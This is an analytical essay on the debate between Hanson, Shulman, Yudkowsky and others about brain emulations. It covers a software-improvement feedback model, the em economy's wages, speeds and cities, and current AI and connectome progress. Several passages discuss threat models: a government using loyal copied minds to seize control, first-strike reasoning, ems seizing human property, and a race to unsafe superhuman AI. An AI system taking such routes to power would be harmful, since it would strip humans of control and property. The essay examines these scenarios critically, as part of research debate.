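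In Shulman's scenario, most emulations work for the project that made them, and power changes hands before world output changes, as in Kokotajlo's examples. Hanson's emulations transform the economy by taking ordinary jobs.

### When emulated engineers improve emulation

The speed of Shulman's scenario depends on a feedback loop. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than it pays a human one, it can put copies of its own best engineers to work on making emulation cheaper. Cheaper emulation means more engineers on the same computers. He describes the loop with three quantities:

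- *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years already spent on improving the design.
- *h* is the amount of computing hardware the project has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run.

A project with 1,000 units of hardware that each run two researchers adds 2,000 researcher-years of knowledge per year. In general, knowledge grows at the rate

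d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

where *e*(*s*) means that efficiency depends on how much the project already knows. Shulman treats *h* as fixed in the short run and doesn't commit himself to any particular form of *e*(*s*), but three simple ones show how much depends on it.

If *e* = √*s*, the project needs four times the knowledge to double its efficiency. Knowledge after time *t* is (√*s*₀ + *ht*/2)², where *s*₀ is the initial stock. This growth is quadratic, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

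If *e* = *s*, doubling the knowledge doubles the efficiency. Knowledge then grows exponentially, as *s*₀ × exp(*ht*), with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/*h*.

If *e* = *s*², doubling the knowledge quadruples the efficiency. Knowledge at time *t* is then *s*₀/(1 − *hs*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at time 1/(*hs*₀). This is hyperbolic growth, as in Kremer's model, but for software on a fixed set of computers.

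To compare them, suppose that in each case the project starts with enough researchers to double its knowledge in a year if efficiency didn't change. The table shows how long it would take to make emulation a thousand times more efficient.

| Efficiency | Growth of knowledge | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | With 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = √*s* | Quadratic | about 2,000 years | about 2 years |
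| *e* = *s* | Exponential | about 7 years | about 2.5 days |
| *e* = *s*² | Infinite in finite time | just under 1 year | about 8.5 hours |

The last column is relevant because Shulman expects a national government to replace a project's few thousand human researchers with millions of emulated ones. With a workforce a thousand times larger, even the slowest case produces a thousandfold gain in about two years.

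Shulman writes that with too little hardware improvement becomes very slow, whereas ten times the right amount causes an explosion. The equation alone doesn't imply this. More hardware makes knowledge follow the same path faster, and only *e*(*s*) determines whether growth slows, stays steady or explodes. His claim makes more sense if we add the human researchers, whom the equation leaves out. As long as they do most of the work, better emulation software hardly changes the total amount of research. Once the hardware can run far more emulated engineers than the project has human ones, each software improvement adds noticeably to the workforce.

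The model also treats researcher-years as interchangeable, so a million people working for a day achieve as much as one person working for 2,700 years. Shulman's own work with Sandberg casts doubt on this. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg writes that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because experiments take time and each one depends on the results of the last. Emulations can partly avoid the problem, since a project can run them faster instead of making more of them, and the experiments take place on computers too. But testing whether a modified mind stays sane for a year still requires simulating a year of its life.

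Efficiency also can't rise forever on fixed hardware. Hanson's guess that savings are easy at first and then hard implies that *e*(*s*) rises steeply and then flattens. If so, he and Shulman could both be right, because software efficiency could grow explosively for the first few orders of magnitude and then very slowly. Even if the explosion ended quickly, a thousandfold gain would let computers that had run a million emulated workers run a billion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a similar feedback loop for AI systems that aren't copies of people.

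### What they disagree about in the technology

Yudkowsky's main technical objection is to the idea that emulations could easily be made far more efficient. He argues that claiming to make a bird emulation thousands of times more efficient without knowing how the bird works is a much stronger claim than claiming to emulate the bird. He also thinks anyone who could do this to a human emulation without driving it insane would know enough to make it smarter. The projects would then soon be upgrading their workers' minds, so Hanson's scenario would no longer be about ordinary people in computers.

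Hanson answers that his savings are relative to a first emulation that probably simulates far more detail than it needs. If an emulation works just as well without a model of every molecule, engineers can discover this without a theory of intelligence, by leaving some molecules out and testing the result. This is a good reply, but it covers only the waste in the first version. It may explain a thousandfold saving if the first project models every protein, but very little if the project starts with simple models of whole cells. Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary.

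Shulman asks why emulations wouldn't design an AI from scratch. He asks whether a month wouldn't be long enough if a researcher could study for a subjective century in one working day and then split into a million copies, each a thousand times faster than a human. Hanson replies that his post deliberately assumes emulation with no other form of machine intelligence. He also worked on AI for years and expects its remaining problems to be very hard, even for an enormously rich society. Even if he is right about how emulations arrive, his scenario could describe only a short period before something else replaces them.

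Yudkowsky also thinks the scenario shouldn't be called a "foom", because emulations are "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and would bring more of the same, only faster. He remarks that a slow enough takeoff is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity. Hanson agrees, and says that most takeoffs may be like this, so anyone who expects an exception should explain why.

### Trade between the leader and its rivals

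Most of the other disputes are more about society than about brains or computers. Hanson noticed this and complained that his critics trusted their intuitions about society over the work of social scientists.

Suppose it costs $10 an hour to run an emulated engineer whose work is worth $100 an hour on the market. Yudkowsky argues that the leading project gets its researchers for $10 while its rivals pay $100, so its advantage keeps growing. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky has overlooked opportunity cost. The leader could rent the engineer out for $100, so using her for its own research costs it $100 too. If firms could gain an advantage by buying from themselves at cost, they would all join giant cooperatives, but in practice conglomerates are often less efficient than smaller firms.

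Hanson is right about any engineer the leader could rent out for $100. But the leader may be able to run a million of them, and the wage would fall long before it had rented them all out. Shulman argues that renting them out could also expose the design. Nobody can rely on the law to protect such a valuable secret, so a firm that wanted only to maximise profit might earn more by keeping its emulations secret and improving them first.

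Miller adds that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed, which would cancel the leader's financial advantage. Shulman replies that this is true if lenders expect someone to enforce the contract. A firm that borrowed to carry out an intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest rates, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay. Hanson's economics applies as long as property rights survive the takeoff, and whether they would is part of the dispute.

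### Would copies of one person stay loyal?

Shulman's state project depends on millions of copies continuing to work for the same goal, which Hanson doubts they would do. He expects profit-seeking firms to scan people who stay sane as emulations and can earn high wages, and thinks such people are unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He points out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also argues that learning to change human nature would take time.

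Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Copies could come to disagree after living separate lives, as twins do, but a project can delete them before their lives have diverged much. It saves a trusted emulation when she is rested and alert, makes a new copy from that saved state for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is finished. Every copy therefore has the loyalties that the project tested in the original.

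The arrangement also raises productivity because every hour of work comes from someone at her best. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also test different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best student. In a competitive market, even a modest advantage might let it outbid independent emulations for computers, so Shulman expects superorganisms to spread unless governments prevent it.

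Some people might agree to be deleted because they regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening out, provided that a nearly identical copy carries on. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought that you die. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for a country. A project needs only a few suitable people, since it can copy them as often as needed. But people's opinions about a thought experiment are weak evidence of how they would behave an hour before their own deletion.

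Loyalty also conflicts with learning. An engineer who returns to a saved state every evening forgets what she discovered that day. The project can save a new version of her that remembers, but somebody then has to test her loyalty again because her new experiences may have changed it. Routine police work might suit a superorganism well, but original research, which Shulman needs for his fast takeoff, would require the copies to live longer and give them more time to change their minds.

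Shulman's most effective argument applies the question of loyalty to Hanson's own scenario, in which most emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. In a post called "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer named Alice on a server farm. A new programming language becomes popular, copies of a programmer named Bob know it better, and the owners prepare to switch the Alices off. If the Alices resist, they will find allies among the many other emulations who expect the same fate, and the owners of capital may lose everything. If the Alices accept deletion, then emulations are obedient enough to staff Shulman's state project.

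The two cases aren't quite the same, because people who give up peacefully when they lose their jobs won't necessarily conquer the world when told to. In the 2012 talk, Hanson also suggests making eviction less brutal by retiring emulations at a thousandth of their normal speed, which would be very cheap. But his peaceful economy needs emulations to respect property rights even when they will die as a result, and it isn't obvious that selection for sanity and high wages would ensure that.

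### Would governments treat emulation as a weapon?

Hanson thinks self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from violence, as it usually does now. Shulman replies that they usually show restraint because they can trade with other people or tax them, and that these reasons disappear if human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a human alive. Altruism would still be a reason for restraint, and he expects most leading states to disarm others rather than kill them.

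Yudkowsky finds it historically unrealistic that emulations who were smarter, faster and more numerous than humans would tolerate for more than a week being owned and traded. Hanson says he never assumed they would be slaves. He says they might be free people who rent their hardware, and that most of his conclusions don't depend on their legal status. He also asks why a poor majority should immediately exterminate a rich minority, given how rarely this happens. Shulman answers that most genocides of the past century involved the murder and dispossession of an unusually prosperous minority. Hanson later compares humans to retirees, who own a great deal and produce little. He says we could kill retirees and take their property but don't, partly because attacking them would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on.

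Hanson also disagrees with Shulman and Miller about relations between states. He sees emulation as one more technology that lets some producers undercut others, and nothing like nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. He accuses Shulman and Miller of assuming that everyone will expect a total war and therefore start one. Miller thinks even a small chance of winning control of the future could push the United States and China into a race in which both neglect safety, although both would prefer to slow down. Shulman says peace is possible but requires either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader's motives. He thinks governments are less likely to knowingly leave emulation to private firms than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

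The superorganism paper illustrates the danger with two powers that can each destroy the other with a first strike, though the attacker would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Such a loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies once it had rebuilt the hardware, so it might be willing to attack. Loyal copies might also make treaties easier to enforce. Each side's inspectors could look everywhere in the other's territory, send only short public messages, and then be restored to an earlier state so that they took no secrets home.

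Shulman has the stronger argument, at least about the motives of states. Emulations could replace soldiers and weapons engineers as well as accountants, so they have obvious military value even if most buyers want them for ordinary work. But a state that wanted to take control would still need time to find suitable people, test them, build up a workforce and improve the software before its rivals had emulations of their own. With a large hardware overhang, a one-year lead might be long enough. If computing power is the last required technology to arrive, the first emulations would be few, slow and expensive, and most of that year could pass before the state had enough of them to matter.

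## What would an economy of emulations be like?

Hanson has written two works on the economy that would follow if no government seized control and emulations took ordinary jobs, as he expects. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (written in 1998 and revised in 2001) is a short mathematical model of growth and wages that applies to any machine that can do a person's job, whether or not it is an emulation. *The Age of Em* (2016) is a long book about emulations in particular, with predictions on topics ranging from cooling pipes to swearing.

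### Why machines would first raise wages and then lower them

Machines have mostly raised wages so far. Hanson wanted a model that fits this record but also allows for what happened to horses, which carriages made more useful and cars replaced. He begins with a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is the stock of ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. The exponents are elasticities. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling labour and both kinds of capital raises output by only about 70%. Growth economists often assume that output would at least double, but Hanson wanted his estimates to be conservative.

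His main change is to define labour as *H* + *U*, where *H* is human workers and *U* is machines intelligent enough to substitute for them perfectly. Ordinary computers complement workers. He assumes that the human population and technology grow at fixed rates, computers get steadily cheaper, capital never wears out, and investors put their money wherever it earns most.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, because an ordinary computer earns more. The human wage is then α*Y*/*H*, or a quarter of output per person, so it rises when output grows faster than the population.

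Once computers become cheap enough, wages fall as fast as computer prices do. An investor who buys a machine worker needs to earn the usual rate of interest and cover the machine's falling price. Suppose the machine costs $100,000, investors want 10%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The machine then has to earn about $45,000 a year. If workers earn more than that, investors keep building machine workers until the wage falls to $45,000. Two years later, the machine costs $50,000 and the wage is $22,500.

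Output speeds up at the same time. Its steady growth rate in the model is

(*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the growth rate of technology, *h* is that of the human population and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. When machine workers arrive, the human term disappears and γ rises from 0.02 to 0.27, because computers take over labour's role in production. With technology growing at 1% a year and population at 1.5%, Hanson gets these results:

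| Case | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years (4.3% a year) |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months (45% a year) |
| As above, but people keep some jobs that only humans can do | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, and all three elasticities are a fifth higher | under 6 months |

Most of the speed-up comes from the falling price of computers. If prices stopped falling just as machine workers arrived, the formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year, no faster than before.

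In another version, technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Output then doubles every 13 months when machines have taken over less than 4% of labour's role. If they take over slightly more, the model has no steady growth rate. Hanson sets this version aside as less conservative. This sensitivity to small changes is a good reason not to take any of the exact figures too seriously.

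Hanson also models machines taking over one kind of job at a time, starting where people have the smallest advantage, because a sudden switch from no machine workers to machines in every job is unrealistic. Each job done well makes the others more valuable, so a machine in one job helps people in the rest. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th-percentile job. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Output per person would more than double in that time, but his equations imply that the human wage would end up about a quarter lower.

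Wages could keep rising if people had an ever larger advantage in the jobs that remained, or if the owners of capital would pay extra to be served by a human. Otherwise, people would need to own capital to share in the growth.

Later writers have applied much the same mechanism to AI in general. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages fall if AI workers multiply much faster than buildings and machines, unless better technology makes up the difference. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the rapid expansion of an AI workforce as one of three main reasons to think economic growth could speed up about tenfold.

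### Free copying and subsistence wages

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls emulations "ems". He assumes that they are cheap to make and easy to copy, and that their owners can run them at different speeds. In his scenario, engineers can make only small tweaks to ems because they still understand brains too poorly to redesign them. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Hanson then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to this world, topic by topic.

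Caplan complains on Econlib that in Hanson's book "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous". In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Alexander likes the book much more, but he doubts that anyone can forecast a society in such detail. Hanson cites a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins as an example of successful forecasting, but Alexander counts only eight of its 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to lose the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander thinks Hanson risks the same mistake when he assumes that competition will produce efficient institutions. Hanson himself is modest about his analysis, which he expects to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% allowing for the chance that they don't.

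The fall in wages is one of the safest predictions because it needs far fewer assumptions than some of the others. Alexander gives the example of a company that needs a thousand programmers. Today it has to find a thousand people, but with ems it could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. If programmers earned much more than the cost of running an em, somebody would make more copies, and the wage would fall.

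Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware, energy and cooling by the time there are scans of a thousand people who compete for jobs, along with a thousand useful tweaks. He doesn't think a single em would be enough, because whoever controlled her could keep the price high. In a comment under Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that a typical em would earn about 10% more than she needs to survive.

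In a comment on one of Caplan's posts, Bill Woolsey asks why anyone would want so many ems. In Thomas Malthus's classic argument, wages fall to subsistence because people like sex and therefore have children, but ems don't reproduce that way. In the 2001 model, ems multiply because each new copy earns a profit for whoever pays for its hardware, so no one has to want a large population. Governments could prevent the fall in wages by restricting copying, but Hanson thinks this would take close surveillance and cooperation across the world, since any place that allowed copying would have cheaper workers.

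An em on a subsistence wage would live in a beautiful virtual world, free of hunger and cold, because such a world costs little compared with running her mind. She would be short of time, though, because she might work 12 hours out of every 24 to pay for her hardware.

### Choosing a speed

People all think at roughly the same speed, but an em can think faster if someone pays for more hardware. In the book's chapter *Scales*, Hanson explains why the range of speeds might be enormous. Nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second, whereas signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. Even if simulating one firing of a neuron took 10,000 switching cycles, an em could run about a million times faster than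 a human.

The brain does many things in parallel, so engineers can speed up an em by spreading the work over more hardware. In Overcoming Bias' *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson therefore expects thinking twice as fast to cost about twice as much, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Above some maximum speed, spending more would not make an em faster. Limits on energy and cooling could also lower the speed up to which cost stays proportional to speed.

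The prices in this example are invented. Suppose running an em at human speed costs 50 cents an hour, half for hardware and half for energy and cooling. She works half the time, so each hour of work has to pay for two hours of life, which cost $1. If she earns 10% more than she needs, her wage is $1.10 an hour. In the table, "subjective" hours are hours as the em experiences them.

| Speed | Cost per calendar hour | Subjective hours lived | Average pay per calendar hour | Pay per subjective hour of work |
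|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | $0.50 | 1 | $0.55 | $1.10 |
| 1,000 times human speed | $500 | 1,000 | $550 | $1.10 |
| One-thousandth, retired | $0.0005 | 0.001 | none | none |

The fast em earns $550 per calendar hour, but she does 500 hours of work in that time, so she earns $1.10 per hour worked. A human who wanted $20 an hour for the same work would cost about 18 times as much. If the price of hardware, energy and cooling halved, the em's wage would halve too. At 5% interest, about $88 would pay for the retired em forever. The fast em could save that much in less than two calendar hours, which she would experience as about ten weeks.

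An employer could pay still less by using short-lived copies, as Shulman's superorganisms do. Hanson calls these copies spurs. They need no sleep or leisure, so in the illustration a spur costs 50 cents per hour of work. Hanson expects spurs to cut costs by a factor of two or three and to do most of the work in the em economy, although whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends.

Hanson expects typical ems to run at about a thousand times human speed, give or take a factor of four. Managers would run faster so they could coordinate more people. Retired ems would slow down, but only so far, because somebody would still have to pay to store their memories. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest useful speed as a ten-billionth of human speed. At that rate, an em running since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

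The cost of speed also limits how much very fast ems can add to growth. In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson criticises the idea that a million researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. They would cost at least as much as a trillion researchers at human speed, and an economy that had only just started making ems couldn't afford them.

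### Who would get copied?

Employers can copy any scanned person, so they have little reason to hire the second-best worker. Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan, and he expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. He infers from research on which workers are most productive that they would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious. Most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, when their productivity peaks. Clans would borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages for their members. In another chapter, *Variations*, he expects the top few clans to gain a slowly growing share of jobs and capital.

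Caplan, who reviewed the book on Econlib in June 2016, thinks Hanson is wrong about which people would be copied. He expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain, and to own them as slaves. He writes that at least 90% of Hanson's details would then be wrong. Hanson thought docility mattered much less than Caplan supposed, and challenged him to check five random pages of the book.

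Caplan published the results in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It and lowered his estimate to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviews the same passages and counts 12 disagreements in 19 usable cases, or 63%. Six of the 12 depend on ems being robot-like, and not counting those as disagreements would lower the figure to about 31%. Five pages are a small sample and neither man is a neutral judge, but the exercise shows which predictions depend on personality. If Caplan is right about docility, much of what Hanson writes about clans, friendship and politics is wrong, but Hanson's arguments about wages and speed would hardly change.

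Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether employers would use pain. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that threats work mainly for routine physical labour, and that nobody gets creative work out of the world's most productive people by torturing them. Caplan answers on Econlib that Hanson's evidence comes from workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. He adds that slave owners' harsh quotas led to a lot of wasteful punishment because the owners often didn't know how much a slave could produce, whereas an owner with thousands of copies of the same worker would know almost exactly.

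In the book, Hanson makes the good economic reply that low wages leave little to gain from slavery. In the illustration above, the owner has to spend $1 to keep the em running for each hour of work, so refusing to pay her saves only 10 cents. But if fear made her more than about 10% more productive, an owner would gain more from that than from keeping her wages. One weapons programme is thin evidence that fear would do this. Hanson's case is also weaker than it looks, because studies of free employees don't tell us much about people who can't leave. He summarised research on slavery to fill the gap, but Bradley Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of the summary's statements were "simply wrong".

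In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so anyone who volunteered would have to believe that the em would be a person and that its owners would treat it well. Without volunteers, somebody would have to kill people to scan them. This suggests that the first volunteers would be promised good treatment, but they could not enforce these promises after the scan unless the law recognised ems.

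### Would ems stay human?

Alexander worries that competition would change the ems after they were copied. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of the brain without harming a body, and restore a saved copy if anything went wrong. They could suppress sexual desire, or control an em's reward centre directly so that she wanted only to finish her task. Researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies, which would remove most of the practical obstacles that slow brain science today. Alexander expects ems to end up as parts of an economy that no longer serves anyone, and he isn't sure that they would still be conscious in any way that mattered.

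Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argues that breaks help even motivated workers get more done, and that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities. People who concentrate only on their immediate task, he says, often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help them do. Hanson notes that Alexander works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays, and doubts that drugs to stop Alexander's mind wandering would make him more productive.

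He also thinks a stripped-down mind would be very hard to make. On a mailing list (*Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson, 2016), he compares the brain to decades-old financial software for which nobody has the readable source code. Even someone with dozens of such programs would struggle to extract a simple, general version.

Hanson is probably right about the first ems. But his argument about wages implies that even a small saving in computing power would be worth a lot. A commenter under his reply to Alexander notes that an em who did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry. Employers wouldn't need to understand the mind to find such a saving, because they could try thousands of changes and keep whatever worked. Hanson's scenario depends on useful tweaks being rare, which he simply assumes in the book. He says in his reply that he isn't offering any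 long-term assurances.

### Hot, crowded cities

People gain from living near one another, but traffic limits how large a city can usefully become. Ems could avoid most traffic by meeting in virtual reality, so Hanson expects nearly all of them to live in a few enormous cities. They couldn't spread out across the world, because signals take time to travel. An em running at a thousand times human speed would notice a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second much as we notice a tenth of a second. Light can travel about 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, so the em could talk naturally only with people within that distance.

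Physical travel would be much worse for emulations. Alexander calculates that an hour's flight would feel like about forty days. Long-distance trade would suffer too, since goods could be nearly obsolete by the time they arrived.

So much computing in one place would produce a lot of heat. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of a city, perhaps carrying icy slurry in and nearly boiling water out. The buildings would be tall near the centre and assembled quickly from standard modules. An em city would look harsh and industrial from outside, but its residents would mostly see pleasant virtual offices.

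In his audit, Caplan objects that telecommuting hasn't made cities much larger, and asks why virtual beings would need to live close together. Hanson answers that ems would find virtual meetings almost as good as real ones, but only at close range. Perhaps a fifth would also do physical work, and all would depend on hardware that needs maintenance. The argument works well for fast ems who talk to one another all day, but less well for ems who work alone or run slowly, so the prediction of very dense cities depends on ems typically running fast.

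### Doubling every month

For most of the book, Hanson assumes that the em economy's output doubles every month. The 2001 model gave a doubling time of 18 months, largely because it has strong diminishing returns even when workers and machines increase together. In the book, he emphasises that factories could make workers as fast as they make other capital, so the economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. He doesn't think the speed of em minds would contribute much to growth.

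Hanson estimates that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce about as much machinery as they contain. He also cites 3D printers that could make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. His other evidence is the historical pattern of growth modes. The 2001 paper mentions a median projection from that pattern that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

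The printer example doesn't show very much, because a printer can't make its own electronics and an em economy would consist mostly of electronics. That economy's growth would depend on how long chip factories, power stations and mines took to produce more of the same. Caplan adds that humans, working at their usual speed, would have to do any crucial job that ems did badly. In Hanson's 2001 model, this would only lengthen the doubling time from 18 to 27 months, but his equation makes it fairly easy to replace a scarce input with a plentiful one. If nothing could replace the human work, growth would slow much more.

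Even if the economy doubled every month, growth would seem slow to an em who runs a thousand times faster than a human. A month would feel like about 83 years to her, so she would experience growth of less than 1% a year. Slower ems would have more trouble, because their jobs would change before they finished their careers.

### What happens to people?

Almost no human could earn a wage competing with ems, except by serving people who preferred a human. But humans would own nearly everything when the em economy began, including the land, shares and patents it needed. Hanson expects their total wealth to grow very quickly, though their share of all wealth would fall because they would invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of their income. Most would live comfortably outside the em cities on income from capital. Anyone without assets or help from a government, a charity or friends would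 probably starve.

Hanson calls biological humans marginal, which Caplan finds absurd. If subsistence farmers owned most of the world's financial assets today, Caplan writes, nobody would describe them as marginalised. He also complains that the book devotes only about 2% of its pages to biological humans. Hanson's defence is that very little happens to them in such a short time. Caplan replies that suddenly becoming fabulously rich is a large event, and asks how it would affect families, religion and politics. His complaint seems fair, especially because Hanson's peaceful outcome depends on the law continuing to protect human property.

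Hanson, who earlier compared humans with retirees, adds that some ems would be retired too, so an attack on human property might threaten theirs. Caplan objects that even a small risk would add up quickly because ems would live through so much history in each calendar year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40% a year.

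His figure requires about a hundred em generations in a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be only 40, and the chance would be about 18% in one year or 33% in two. The 0.5% is also invented, and the risks might not be independent, since the same clans could stay in power for many generations. But faster minds do have more opportunities to change their institutions before people can react. Hanson replies that he offered only "a reasonable hope". Caplan then asks whether his argument is wrong, and if so why, but Hanson's later posts in the exchange concentrate on growth and slavery.

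In a summary on Econlib, Caplan combines this with his view of docility. If ems are robot-like, humans stay in charge and have nothing to fear from them. If ems are much like us, as Hanson thinks, they might come to see themselves as a separate people with a rich and useless upper class. Hanson's most appealing claim, that ems would still be recognisably human, is therefore also the reason to worry about how they would treat everyone else.

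Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two of calendar time. If the economy doubled every month, that would allow 12 to 24 doublings, compared with about ten so far in the industrial era. A typical em clan would live through one or two thousand subjective years, long enough for some new technology or institution to replace the em economy. He says he can't see far beyond that point. In a comment under Alexander's review, Kokotajlo calls the scenario "very incomplete" for this reason. Kokotajlo expects ems to build a superhuman AI that isn't based on a human brain, and thinks fierce competition between ems could leave too little time to make it safe.

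## Could emulations still arrive before other human-level AI?

Hanson's em economy depends on brain emulation working before other software can do most human jobs. That other software might be handwritten code or, like today's large language models, a system trained from scratch on data. When *The Age of Em* came out in 2016, Hanson thought emulations would arrive within roughly a century and the alternatives would take two to four centuries.

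### Two to four centuries

The longer estimate comes from an informal survey in which Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5–10%, and at that pace covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander complained in his review that Hanson had set aside a more formal poll, in which researchers forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Hanson's preference for his own survey is reasonable, since researchers probably know more about their field's past than about its future. But his calculation assumes a constant pace. If the last 20 years covered 7.5% of the distance and each later 20-year period covers twice as much as the one before, AI would reach human level in about 60 years.

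Hanson also argued that other human-level AI could take months to follow emulations, rather than the hours some people expected. He measures the gap in economic doublings, assuming that AI research keeps its pace relative to other kinds of innovation. Three centuries at one doubling every 15 years is 20 doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubled monthly. He expects typical ems to run fast enough to fit a century-long career into each doubling, so those ten months would contain at least a thousand subjective years. Hanson doubts that what researchers could learn from inspecting a working brain would even double the relative pace of AI research.

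By the same method, if other AI is only 20 years away at the present pace when emulations arrive, 1.3 doublings remain and the em era lasts only about six weeks.

In 2016 Hanson was unimpressed by people who expected full human-level AI within a decade or two, because he remembered earlier demonstrations that had seemed just as striking. Ten years later, people still do most jobs, but the pace of progress in trained AI is hard to reconcile with his survey. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. That is roughly a 270-fold increase in three years. In Anthropic's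 surveys of its own staff, the estimated boost to coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though employees may well overrate it.

Neither figure shows what fraction of the way to human ability AI has come, and both mostly concern software, where AI may be unusually strong. Still, a reader who later commented that Hanson's post had "aged badly" was probably right about its timeline of centuries.

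### How much of a brain can anyone copy?

Emulation has made progress too, from a much earlier stage. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

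Scanning a brain in enough detail produces a map of its wiring, called a connectome. To make one, researchers cut a dead brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. They also need recordings from living animals to model the cells. The table, based mostly on the same 2025 report, shows how far each kind of work has progressed.

| Animal | Wiring map at the level of single synapses | Neurons recorded at the same time |
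|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete (302 neurons), about ten versions | About half the nervous system |
| Fruit fly | Complete for the brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1% of the brain |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre; 104 neurons fully checked out of some 16,000 | Very small areas, in hospital patients |

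The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Even in the smaller animals, the recordings last only minutes or hours and are often too slow to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's roughly 86 billion would cost more than $8 trillion. The actual cost could be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet, projects a cost approaching $1 per neuron by 2030. It uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, which would require costs of about $14 and $1.20 per neuron.

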